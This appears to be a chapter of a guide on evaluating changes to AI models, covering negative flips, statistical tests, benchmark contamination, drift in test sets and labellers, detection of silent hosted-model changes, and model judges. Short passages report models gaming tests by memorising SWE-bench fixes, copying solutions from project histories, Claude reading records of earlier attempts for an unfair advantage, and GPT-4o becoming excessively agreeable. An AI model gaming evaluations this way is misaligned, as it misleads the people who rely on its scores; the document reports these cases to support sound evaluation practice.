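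The new model corrected 14 of the old model's errors. It also got 10 cases wrong that the old model had gotten right, which are called negative flips. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct answers that became negative flips, here 10 out of 376, or 2.7 percent. With this many cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 4.8 percent.

The office can use McNemar's test to check whether the net gain of four cases could be due to chance. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), for example, uses it to compare a Yiddish language model with a version of Llama, Meta's family of models. The test ignores the 376 cases on which the office's two models did equally well or badly, since these contain no evidence of a difference. If neither model were better, each of the 24 changed cases would be as likely to be a repair as a breakage. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 would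 then turn up 54 percent of the time, so chance could easily explain the result. The split would have to be at least 18 to 6 for that figure to fall below the customary 5 percent.

The estimated gain is one percentage point, with a 95 percent interval from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 3.4. The office compared results case by case, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends, which gives a margin of 2.4 points either way. Comparing only the two totals would have given a margin of 3.2 points. If repairs and breakages continued in the same proportions, the office would still need roughly 2,500 cases for the gain to be statistically significant.

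The gaps between models in published rankings are often just as uncertain. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a public comparison of nine models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Some of the 24 changes may not come from the new model, because a model's answers can vary from one run to the next. The office can measure this variation by running the old model twice and counting the verdicts that change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a comparison of a model with itself as a control, since there is no true difference to detect. If 8 of the old model's answers go from right to wrong between two runs and 8 others go from wrong to right, 10 negative flips with the new model are unremarkable.

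If the old model hardly varies, someone should read the 10 broken cases even though the net gain is uncertain, because a corrected date and a newly omitted flood exclusion count the same in the total. If the test cases represent the office's work, 10 in 400 corresponds to 50 newly faulty summaries among the 2,000 it produces each month. These may be in types of claim that the reviewer has come to regard as safe.

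### How common negative flips are

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) measured negative flips in updates of open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. Their main comparison covers five updates and six public tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Average accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations. The table gives the negative flip rates for four of the tests.

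| Update | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition mathematics) | MBPP (short programs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 29.3% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 29.1% | 8.1% | 20.0% | 10.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 28.3% | 23.6% | 55.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 27.4% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 24.7% | 4.9% | 17.7% | 12.9% |

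In one of the broken GSM8K problems, a teacher has five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students who each pay $15. Qwen 2.5 correctly answered $7,425, but Qwen 3 answered $2,925, the total from counting one weekday instead of five.

The highest rates come from tests on which the old model did badly. The new Mistral model got more than half of the MATH problems its predecessor had solved wrong, but the predecessor had solved only 449 of 5,000. The old models answered no more than 42 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, presumably some of them by lucky guesses. The lowest rate, 2.6 percent, comes from a model that already solved more than 90 percent of the problems, which is closer to the insurance office's situation. All the models in the study were small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the rates are a poor guide to large hosted models.

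Sheng and Lu mainly tried to predict which answers an update would break, so that a system could send those requests to a person or back to the old model. They tested signals such as the new model's confidence in its answer and the difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to the same text. No signal worked best throughout. Confidence worked well on multiple-choice questions when the researchers included only questions the old model had answered correctly. On MMLU-Pro, a randomly chosen negative flip then ranked as riskier than a randomly chosen unbroken answer 82 to 85 percent of the time. But a user without an answer key doesn't know which questions the old model got right, and on the full set of questions the figure fell to between 59 and 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

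Sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model raised accuracy by 1.8 points in one example, left it unchanged in another and lowered it by 0.3 points in a third. The results were mixed because the old model also gets some answers wrong that the new one gets right. Most of the signals require access to a model's internals, which providers of closed models do not offer, so labelled cases remain the practical way for most offices to find negative flips.

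Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, studied a task closer to office work. They asked 23 versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama to grade, from 0 to 3, how well a passage answers a search query. A grade counted as correct only if it matched the human grade exactly. The paper reports that, with a simple prompt, Llama 3.1 misgraded 6.7 percent of the passages Llama 3 had graded correctly, and Llama 3 misgraded 21.8 percent of those Llama 3.1 had graded correctly.

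These figures fit the paper's accuracy results only if they are shares of all the passages judged, because the difference between them, 15.1 points, is about how much accuracy rose between the two versions. Llama 3 graded only about 23 percent of the passages correctly, so a loss of 6.7 percent of all passages is about 29 percent of its correct judgements. Moving back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 loses more than half of Llama 3.1's correct judgements. Published flip rates are directly comparable only if they are shares of the same total. For example, the insurance office's 10 broken cases are 2.7 percent of the old model's correct answers but 2.5 percent of the whole set.

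Switching back to the older model loses more correct judgements because Llama 3.1 was a much better judge. But the losses from upgrading show that even a large overall improvement can turn many correct judgements into wrong ones. An office that returns to an older model, perhaps because it is cheaper, should test that change as carefully as an upgrade.

The effect of changing models also depends on the prompt. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, exact agreement with the 2019 human grades fell from 56 to 36 percent with the simple prompt, but rose from 39 to 45 percent with a prompt that had the model work through a list of questions. A test result therefore applies to a particular combination of model and prompt. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a frozen set of cases whenever the model, prompt, search ranking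 or document collection changes. Scheduled reruns can also help reveal changes the provider has not announced.

### When models have seen the cases

A test loses its value if the model has already been exposed to the answers. The best-documented example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024. Each problem describes a fault in an open-source Python project, and hidden tests check whether the model's repair works. Expert software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems to select the 500, with three engineers reviewing each one. For more than a year, AI companies routinely reported their models' scores on the set.

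In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped using the benchmark for that purpose. Its researchers used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about what they had memorized. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash returned details of the task and the full fix, with line numbers, when given only a problem's ID.

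The tests themselves were also faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so correct repairs that used another name failed. The audit covered only these harder problems, so its rate does not apply to the whole set, but at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 percent, were flawed. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, had earlier put the error rate at 5 to 10 percent and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

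The two faults made each other worse. A capable model that had not been trained on the problems would fail many of the flawed ones, while a model that had memorized the original fix could supply the unstated detail and pass. A higher score could therefore reflect more exposure to the answers rather than more skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the software's release notes that the tests required but the problem description did not explicitly ask for.

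OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI estimated in a later audit that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. Some had tests that checked too little, so incomplete repairs passed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from the projects' version histories.

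Private cases are much less likely to end up in training data, but they can leak in the same way as those stored histories. If the office's model can search the claims archive, it may find a colleague's summary of the claim being tested. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude similarly gained an unfair advantage by reading records of earlier attempts. Staff can also leak a case by pasting it into the model's instructions as an example. The office should run its tests without access to the archive, keep the expected answers out of anything it sends to the provider, and move any exposed case from the hidden part of the set to the visible part.

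### When every model scores near the top

A set can also become too easy. Suppose a later model gets 396 of the 400 cases right. Even a perfect successor could improve on only 4 of them. If two equally good models differed on 4 cases, the same model would win all 4 by chance 12.5 percent of the time, so no model could now show a statistically significant improvement on this set. Anthropic reports that the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests gave the model a single attempt at each task and missed the gains on longer, more complex work.

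Easy cases are still useful for detecting losses, since a model that has always passed them should keep passing them. Anthropic suggests moving them into a separate set, with an expected pass rate near 100 percent, and writing harder cases to measure improvement. The harder cases can come from claims that the reviewer recently had to correct. If no model ever passes a case, the office should recheck the expected answer before concluding that the case is difficult.

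### When the work has moved on

The insurance office starts to cover home batteries, and a year later a quarter of its claims involve them. The 400 test cases remain correct, but none involve batteries. If the model handles 95 percent of the older kinds of claim correctly but only 80 percent of the battery claims, its real accuracy is about 91 percent, while the test still shows 95 percent.

Expected answers can also become wrong when the office amends a policy, just as a software test does when the excess rises. Each case should therefore include the version of the policy it uses. The old answer remains correct for the old policy, which may still matter for late claims.

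Test scores won't show either problem, so someone has to compare the set with current work. The office could draw 30 recent claims at random each month and count how many belong to a type that the set covers. If 8 of the 30 don't, the set needs new cases, even if the model's latest score is its highest yet.

### When the labellers' criteria have shifted

People's idea of a good answer can change as they read more answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They gave nine practitioners who used language models in real products EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks. The participants were given the task of checking a model's extraction of names and other entities from 100 tweets. They graded outputs as good or bad while EvalGen searched for checks that matched their grades.

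Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. All five wanted to add criteria after seeing unexpected kinds of mistakes, and all five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for instance, at first failed any output with an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that *most* entities be proper nouns. One of these two also gave bad grades to outputs that did not seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Another participant, unsure how to treat hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

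The study was small and short, and it did not measure how far drift alters a model's score. It does show why an office can't write its criteria first and freeze them forever, since people discover some criteria only by reading outputs. Shankar and colleagues add that a new model can itself cause drift, because it produces outputs the labellers have not seen before. Suppose the office's old model paraphrased exclusions and the new one quotes them exactly. After a few months of exact quotations, reviewers may start to reject paraphrases they once accepted. A difference between this year's score and last year's could then reflect the change in standards as well as the change in model.

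To detect this, the office can mix 50 old summaries into the reviewers' current work without their earlier labels. If the reviewers now reject 6 that they used to accept, their standard has become stricter. The office must decide whether the stricter standard is right. If it is, the reviewers should record it as a new version of the criteria and regrade the saved outputs of both models under it. An AI grader's standard can change too, and users check for that with a separate set of fixed, human-labelled cases.

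### Replacing cases without losing the comparison

A test set needs new cases to stay relevant and old ones so that results can be compared over time. The office can run old and new cases side by side before it retires any. For example, to replace 100 of its 400 cases with claims about home batteries, it would first run the current model on the 400 existing cases and the 100 new ones, with the same instructions and marking.

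| Group of cases | Current model | Next model |
|---|---|---|
| 300 that stay | 281 right | 283 right |
| 100 due to retire | 99 right | not run |
| 100 new | 86 right | 93 right |
| Old set of 400 | 380 (95.0%) | |
| New set of 400 | 367 (91.8%) | 376 (94.0%) |

The current model scores 380 on the old cases and 367 on the new ones. Without the overlap, the office would compare the next model's 376 with the old 380 and conclude that the next model was worse. The correct comparison is 376 with 367, a gain of nine cases. The office can apply McNemar's test to the 400 cases on which both models were tested.

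A workable refresh rule has five steps:

1. Two people label the new cases under the current version of the criteria.
2. The office runs the current model on all the old and new cases and saves every output.
3. It records the model's score on the outgoing set and on the incoming one.
4. Only then does it retire cases, noting the reason for each. Cases about policies that it no longer handles can go, while cases that have merely become easy move to the set that detects losses.
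5. It compares the next model with the current one only on cases that both have run.

If the office replaces no more than a quarter of the cases at a time, consecutive versions share most of their cases. The office also has to finish the overlap run before the provider withdraws the current model, because nobody can run a withdrawn model on a new case. Reviewers can regrade saved outputs at any time.

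## Finding out that a hosted AI service has changed

The insurance office can use its test cases to judge a changed service, but only if it knows when to run them. Providers announce some changes in advance, such as the retirement of a model. They make other changes without telling users, and the product keeps its name. The office may then notice only when its reviewer starts to find more errors.

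### What can change under one name

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a hosted model's name only directs a request to a service. The provider builds that service from several layers and updates each on its own schedule.

| Layer | What it is | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers a model learns in training | In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which became excessively agreeable, and reversed the update within four days |
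| Serving software and hardware | The programs and chips that run the weights | A host stores the weights as shorter, less exact numbers to save money |
| Hidden instructions | Text that the provider adds to each request | In April 2026 Anthropic instructed its programming tool, Claude Code, to keep replies short |
| Default settings | Choices that apply unless the user overrides them | In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort |
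| Connected tools | Search, document retrieval and other software around the model | A document search starts to return last year's policy |

Numerical precision matters because a model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word, and rounding the weights shifts those probabilities slightly. Most answers stay the same, but where two words were almost equally likely, the model may now choose the other one and continue differently.

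### Retirement and notice

According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. On September 30, 2026, for example, it told customers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on November 30. Requests to a retired model fail, so the change is hard to miss. The 60-day minimum applies only to platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud have their own retirement dates.

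OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but previews may get only two weeks. It can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, 2027, only three months later. The page that lists this schedule also gives the six-month minimum but does not explain the difference. A user complained on OpenAI's community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". Notice periods apply only to planned retirements, not to other withdrawals such as that of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

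Sixty days is a short time to label new cases, run both models, read the negative flips and adjust the office's instructions. The office can start earlier, because Anthropic publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model. Claude Opus 5.5 should remain available until at least September 22, 2027. The date for Claude Haiku 4.5 was October 15, 2026, so Anthropic could now announce its retirement at any time.

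Providers also retire the tools used for checking. OpenAI set November 30, 2026, as the shutdown date for its hosted evaluation dashboard and told customers to move to another tool.

### What pinning a version fixes

A user pins a version by requesting a model under an exact name, usually one with a date, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The provider can point the general name, gpt-4o, at a newer model, but the dated name should refer to the same weights until the provider retires the model. Pinning prevents an unexpected switch of model, but the other layers of the service can still change.

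Ristea and Mavroudis examined a label that OpenAI's older interface attaches to each answer to identify the server configuration behind it. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they collected 69,600 labels by sending the same request 11,600 times to each of six model names. Four of the names included a date, and even these returned between 37 and 163 different labels each. No label accounted for more than 19 percent of any name's answers.

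Pinning a dated version did have some effect, since two of the dated versions shared no labels with any other name. The many labels don't prove that the answers differed, because OpenAI has not documented exactly what makes a label change, and moving a request between equivalent servers may be enough. OpenAI has now deprecated the label and left it out of its newer interface, so users can no longer rely on it even as a warning.

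A model choice saved inside a product gives less protection than a pinned version. In a recent Claude Code update, Anthropic moved users who had selected Fable 5.1 to the general name "fable". This happened immediately on individual plans, but organisations on team and enterprise plans had to allow it first. Users who wanted Fable 5.1 had to switch back.

### Why detection needs statistics

An unchanged service can give different answers to the same request, so the office can't detect a change by repeating a request each day until the answer differs. Models generate words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Providers also process each request in a batch with other customers' requests, and the batch size slightly alters the arithmetic. Detection methods therefore compare many answers from two periods and test whether they differ by more than this ordinary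 variation.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A test that wrongly reports a change 5 percent of the time would do so about 18 times a year if the office ran it daily. An hourly test would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 8,760 to average one false alarm a year.

### Comparing samples of answers

Asked to pick a random number, a model tends to favour certain numbers, and different models have different favourites. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use such habits to catch resellers that secretly substitute a cheaper model. Their test has four steps:

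1. Ask a trusted copy of the model five simple multiple-choice questions, 1,000 times each, and count the answers.
2. Ask the suspect service the same questions 50 times each.
3. For each question, calculate how often chance alone would produce such a large difference between the two sets of counts.
4. Combine the five results in a way that lets strong evidence from one question count even if the others show little.

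Suppose the trusted model returns red 700 times in 1,000, blue 200 times and green 100 times, while the suspect service returns red 22 times in 50, blue 20 times and green 8 times. If the service were running the trusted model, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 4 times in 10,000.

The test needs only the text of the answers. For the four models in the paper's cost analysis, collecting the reference cost between $0.06 and $0.96, and each later check cost between $0.003 and $0.048. These checks were correct more than 99.5 percent of the time. The insurance office could use the same test with its own earlier answers as the reference. However, these results come from replacing a whole model, so they are weak evidence of how well the test detects smaller changes. Miao and colleagues also found that a changed setting could trigger an alarm even when the model was the same.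 Such an alarm is useful to an office that wants to know about any change, but it could lead a customer to accuse an honest reseller of fraud.

### Tracking the probabilities of single tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Some providers will return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. If a token's probability falls from 60 to 55 percent, the numbers show it immediately, whereas a reader of the text would need many answers to notice. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use this in the following way:

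1. Send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the returned probabilities. Repeat this to build up a batch of answers.
2. Average the logarithm for each token over the batch, and do the same for a later batch.
3. Take the size of the difference for each token and average these differences.
4. Shuffle the answers between the two batches many times and recalculate. If the shuffled batches rarely differ as much as the real ones, the service has probably changed.

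For example, if the averages for three tokens move from −0.7, −1.2 and −3.0 to −0.9, −1.0 and −3.3, the average difference is 0.23.

In tests on five small open-weight models, the method could detect a single step of additional training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for an earlier method based on text samples and $332 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions. The main obstacle is access to the probabilities the method needs. The researchers tested endpoints (each a model as offered by one provider) on OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI providers. Only 164 of the 710 that responded, or 23 percent, returned probabilities.

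Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. They compared each day's answers with the previous day's. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if the average difference exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent level for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

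| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 189 | 37 | 0.86 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the monitored endpoints served such models. But Azure, OpenAI and xAI together still had far fewer suspected changes per endpoint per year of monitoring, about 0.3 compared with about 1.1 for the other seven providers. The lower rate is based on only three changes.

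The researchers contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes, and none confirmed one. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The study's strict alarm rule could have missed small changes, so detecting none at OpenAI doesn't show that nothing changed there. One of the OpenAI endpoints was gpt-4o-2024-08-06, for which Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 configuration labels a few months later.

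### Probing with nearly tied answers

At the lowest temperature, a model should always choose the most probable token. If two tokens are almost exactly tied, tiny variations in the arithmetic decide between them and the answer varies. Even a small change to the model can break the tie, after which the same answer appears every time. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, turn this into a test that needs only the text of the answers:

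1. Send many very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature. Keep five that produce more than one answer.
2. Send each of the five 50 times and record how often each answer appears.
3. At every later check, send each prompt three times and compare the answers with the record.

If each of five prompts has two equally likely answers, an unchanged service will answer a given prompt the same way three times in a row 25 percent of the time. It will do this on all five prompts only about 0.1 percent of the time.

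Hourly monitoring with this method would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers found at least one suitable prompt for 78 percent of the 131 endpoints they searched. The method requires control of the temperature, which Anthropic no longer allows on its newer models. It also fails if the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the user then can't see the first token.

In a separate trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on 8. One had a public explanation. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The company recorded this in its changelog, but a customer who didn't read it would have received answers from the new model under the old name.

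### Behavioural fingerprints

The prompts for the near-tie method suit one model and may stop working after a change. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, instead send the same set of ordinary prompts to every service:

1. Send each prompt several times, 800 short requests in all, and convert every answer into a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. The result is the service's fingerprint.
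2. Take a new fingerprint every few hours and measure its distance from the first, allowing for the spread of answers within each.
3. Add up the evidence from successive fingerprints, and report a change only when the total passes a threshold. The latest fingerprint then becomes the new baseline.

Adding up the evidence keeps repeated testing from producing many false alarms. In controlled tests, the system reported each change of model family, model version, serving software or numerical precision at the next fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

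| Method | Access needed | Requests per check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing samples | Text of answers and a trusted reference | 250 | About $1 to $18 a year if run daily |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities returned with answers | 1 | $0.14 a year if run hourly |
| Nearly tied answers | Text of answers and control of temperature | 15 | About $2.20 a year if run hourly |
| Behavioural fingerprints | Text of answers | 800 | No published figure |

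### Why an open model can change at a host

An open-weight model can behave differently from one hosting company to another because each company chooses its own serving software, precision and hardware. Like Together AI, a company can also point the model's name at another model. Leshin and colleagues monitored Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct at several companies in November 2025. They detected no change at Moonshot, which created the model, but nearly every fingerprint triggered an alarm at DeepInfra. An endpoint like DeepInfra's may be sending requests to different kinds of server all the time, in which case there is no single date on which it changed.

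### The serving faults of August and September 2025

Faults in how a model is served can make its answers worse even when its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of requests from August 5 and 16 percent in the worst hour on August 31. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third, a bug in the software that prepares the model's calculations for Google's chips, sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

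Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other.

If the insurance office had run its 400 hidden cases, an average of about 3 would have been misrouted at the August 5 rate and 64 at the worst rate. But follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so some customers got many bad answers while others got none. One customer's monitoring could therefore have missed a fault that was affecting another.

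### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The next spring, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the product.

| Introduced | Change | Unwanted effect | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays | Users found the tool less intelligent | April 7 |
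| March 26 | Cleared old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | A bug kept clearing it at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive | April 10 |
| April 16 | Added an instruction limiting the length of replies | Coding quality fell | April 20 |

Internal tests had detected the first effect, showing slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays. Anthropic considered this a good tradeoff. It told users about the new default inside the product, and most users kept that setting, but Anthropic reversed the decision after complaints.

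The second change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

Anthropic tested the third change for several weeks and saw no decline on the evaluations it had chosen. Later, it ran a broader set while removing lines from the instructions one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop. The office could easily miss a drop of about that size with its 400 cases. If 30 cases broke and 18 improved, the net loss of 12 would not be statistically significant.

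Anthropic reports that its API, which other companies' software uses to reach the models, was unaffected. A detector connected to the API would therefore have found nothing. InfoQ (2026) quotes a user who asked the company to at least tell users when the hidden instructions have changed. Anthropic has since promised to test every such change more broadly, release more gradually and increase staff use of the public version.

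One user had measured a decline before Anthropic published its account. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyses 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, such as reading or editing a file, from January 30 to April 1. Claude read 6.6 files for every edit in the first two weeks, but only 2.0 between March 8 and 23. The share of edits made to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2 to 33.7 percent, and the user interrupted it about six times as often per tool call. LeadDev credits Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD, with a widely circulated GitHub analysis that had a similar finding.

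The audit is good evidence that the tool's behaviour changed in this user's work, but weaker evidence of the cause. Most of the fall in reading came in mid-February, before the first of Anthropic's three changes. The user's work also changed in March, from 1–3 sessions at once to 5–10 or more, across ten projects. The analysis, which Claude wrote from the user's logs, measures habits such as reading before editing, not whether the finished code was correct.

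The audit links the decline to an update that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the update affected only the display. He pointed to the lower default effort and to a change on February 9 that let the model decide how long to reason. The February 9 change fits the timing of the decline better, but the logs are not enough to separate its effect from the effect of a different mix of tasks.

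### From "it changed" to "it got worse"

A detector can raise an alarm over a harmless change. In the token-probability study, one alarm at Chutes came from an endpoint where the tokens' text had changed but their probabilities had not, probably because of a superficial change in the software that converts between numbers and text. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues asked the hosting company Parasail about an alarm, and it confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. A detector that took its baseline during the faults of August 2025 could also have raised an alarm when Anthropic fixed them.

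Even a large fall in a score needs interpretation. In a 2023 study, the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 percent between March and June. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes this as happening without any version change, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared openly different versions. The measure also depends on format, since correct code with a sentence of explanation around it will not run directly.

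Output quality can also fall when the service stays the same but the user's inputs change. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) distinguishes such a shift from a provider's silent update, and notes that longer inputs can lower quality. A change detector would not have reported that the insurance office had begun receiving battery claims, because a detector keeps sending the same prompts.

The office therefore needs a detector as well as its test set and its monthly sample of recent claims. Testing quality constantly can be expensive. One project ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A cheap detector can run hourly, and the office can rerun its 400 cases on a fixed schedule and whenever the detector raises an alarm.

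| Change detector | Score on the test set | Errors in current work | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Steady | Steady | A change that does not matter to the office |
| Alarm | Lower | More | A change that made the service worse |
| No alarm | Lower | More | A change in a layer the detector does not reach |
| No alarm | Steady | More | New kinds of work that the test set does not cover |

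The third row shows what a Claude Code user with a detector on the API might have seen. To locate such a change, the office can run the same cases through the product its staff use and through the API with its own saved instructions. If only the product's score has fallen, the cause is probably in the hidden instructions, default settings or connected tools. The office needs earlier results from both routes, so it has to start saving them before anything goes wrong.

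## AI systems as checkers

Each time the insurance office reruns its 400 test cases, it has to check 400 new summaries. Software can check the dates and amounts, but deciding whether a summary covers the relevant exclusions takes a person or a model judge, which is an AI model that scores or checks another model's output. Model judges are cheap enough to run on every summary, but they make mistakes and their behaviour can change, so people have to check the judges too.

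### How a model judge works

The office sends the judge the claim file, the policy, the summary and written criteria. The judge returns a verdict and a reason in a fixed format that software can read. Other judges give a score or pick the better of two answers.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes AI judges that check short AI-written explanations of why Netflix recommends a title. Each of three judges applies one criterion. If an explanation fails, the model that wrote it receives the judge's reason and tries again, up to three times. If it still fails, the system drops the explanation. During a five-week test, the judges checked hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, and over 75 percent passed.

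Irrelevant details, such as the order in which answers appear, can change an AI judge's verdict. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked AI judges to pick the better of two answers, then swapped the order. The swap changed 32 percent of the weakest judge's verdicts and 14.7 percent of those from MiniMax-M2.7, a much more accurate judge. Users can run each comparison in both orders and send it to a person if the verdicts differ.

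A judge also tends to accept mistakes that it would make itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for marking other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated more accurate models because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong.

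### Calibrating a judge against people

People calibrate a judge by labeling a set of cases, comparing their labels with the judge's verdicts, and revising the criteria until the two agree well enough. The office can then calculate the judge's hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′ on separate cases, as it would for a human reviewer.

Netflix started with about 900 labelled explanations. Some 54 percent were failures, far more than in normal output, because a realistic sample would have contained too few failures to learn from. (A hundred random summaries from the insurance office would include only about three omissions.) The human raters gave a reason for every failure, and the team used these reasons to tune each judge:

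1. The judge marks the labelled explanations.
2. Where the judge and the raters both failed an explanation, a second model compares their reasons.
3. A third model rewrites the criteria to correct wrong verdicts, as well as right verdicts with the wrong reason.
4. The team keeps the version that does best on separate cases. The share of bad explanations rejected counts three times as much as the share of good ones passed.

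For one of the three criteria, correcting only the wrong verdicts produced almost no improvement, but using the reasons as well improved the results. Reasons also matter in the insurance office, where an AI judge might fail a summary for clumsy wording when the real fault is a missing flood exclusion. The verdict counts as correct, but the judge would probably miss the same omission in a well-written summary.

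### Three changes that look alike

Suppose the judge passed 94 percent of summaries last month and 90 percent this month. The working model may have become worse, the judge may have become stricter, or the claims may have become harder. Any of these could lower the pass rate, so the drop alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

An AI judge can change even when its users change nothing. *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of bias in compressed models, used a Gemini judge and rescored stored answers on a later day. Gemini's rate fell from 12.5 to 8.5 percent for one group of answers and rose from 18.9 to 20.4 percent for another. The likely cause was the program that sent requests to Gemini, which had updated itself and begun adding about 520 tokens to each request. The researchers turned off automatic updates and rescored the affected comparisons.

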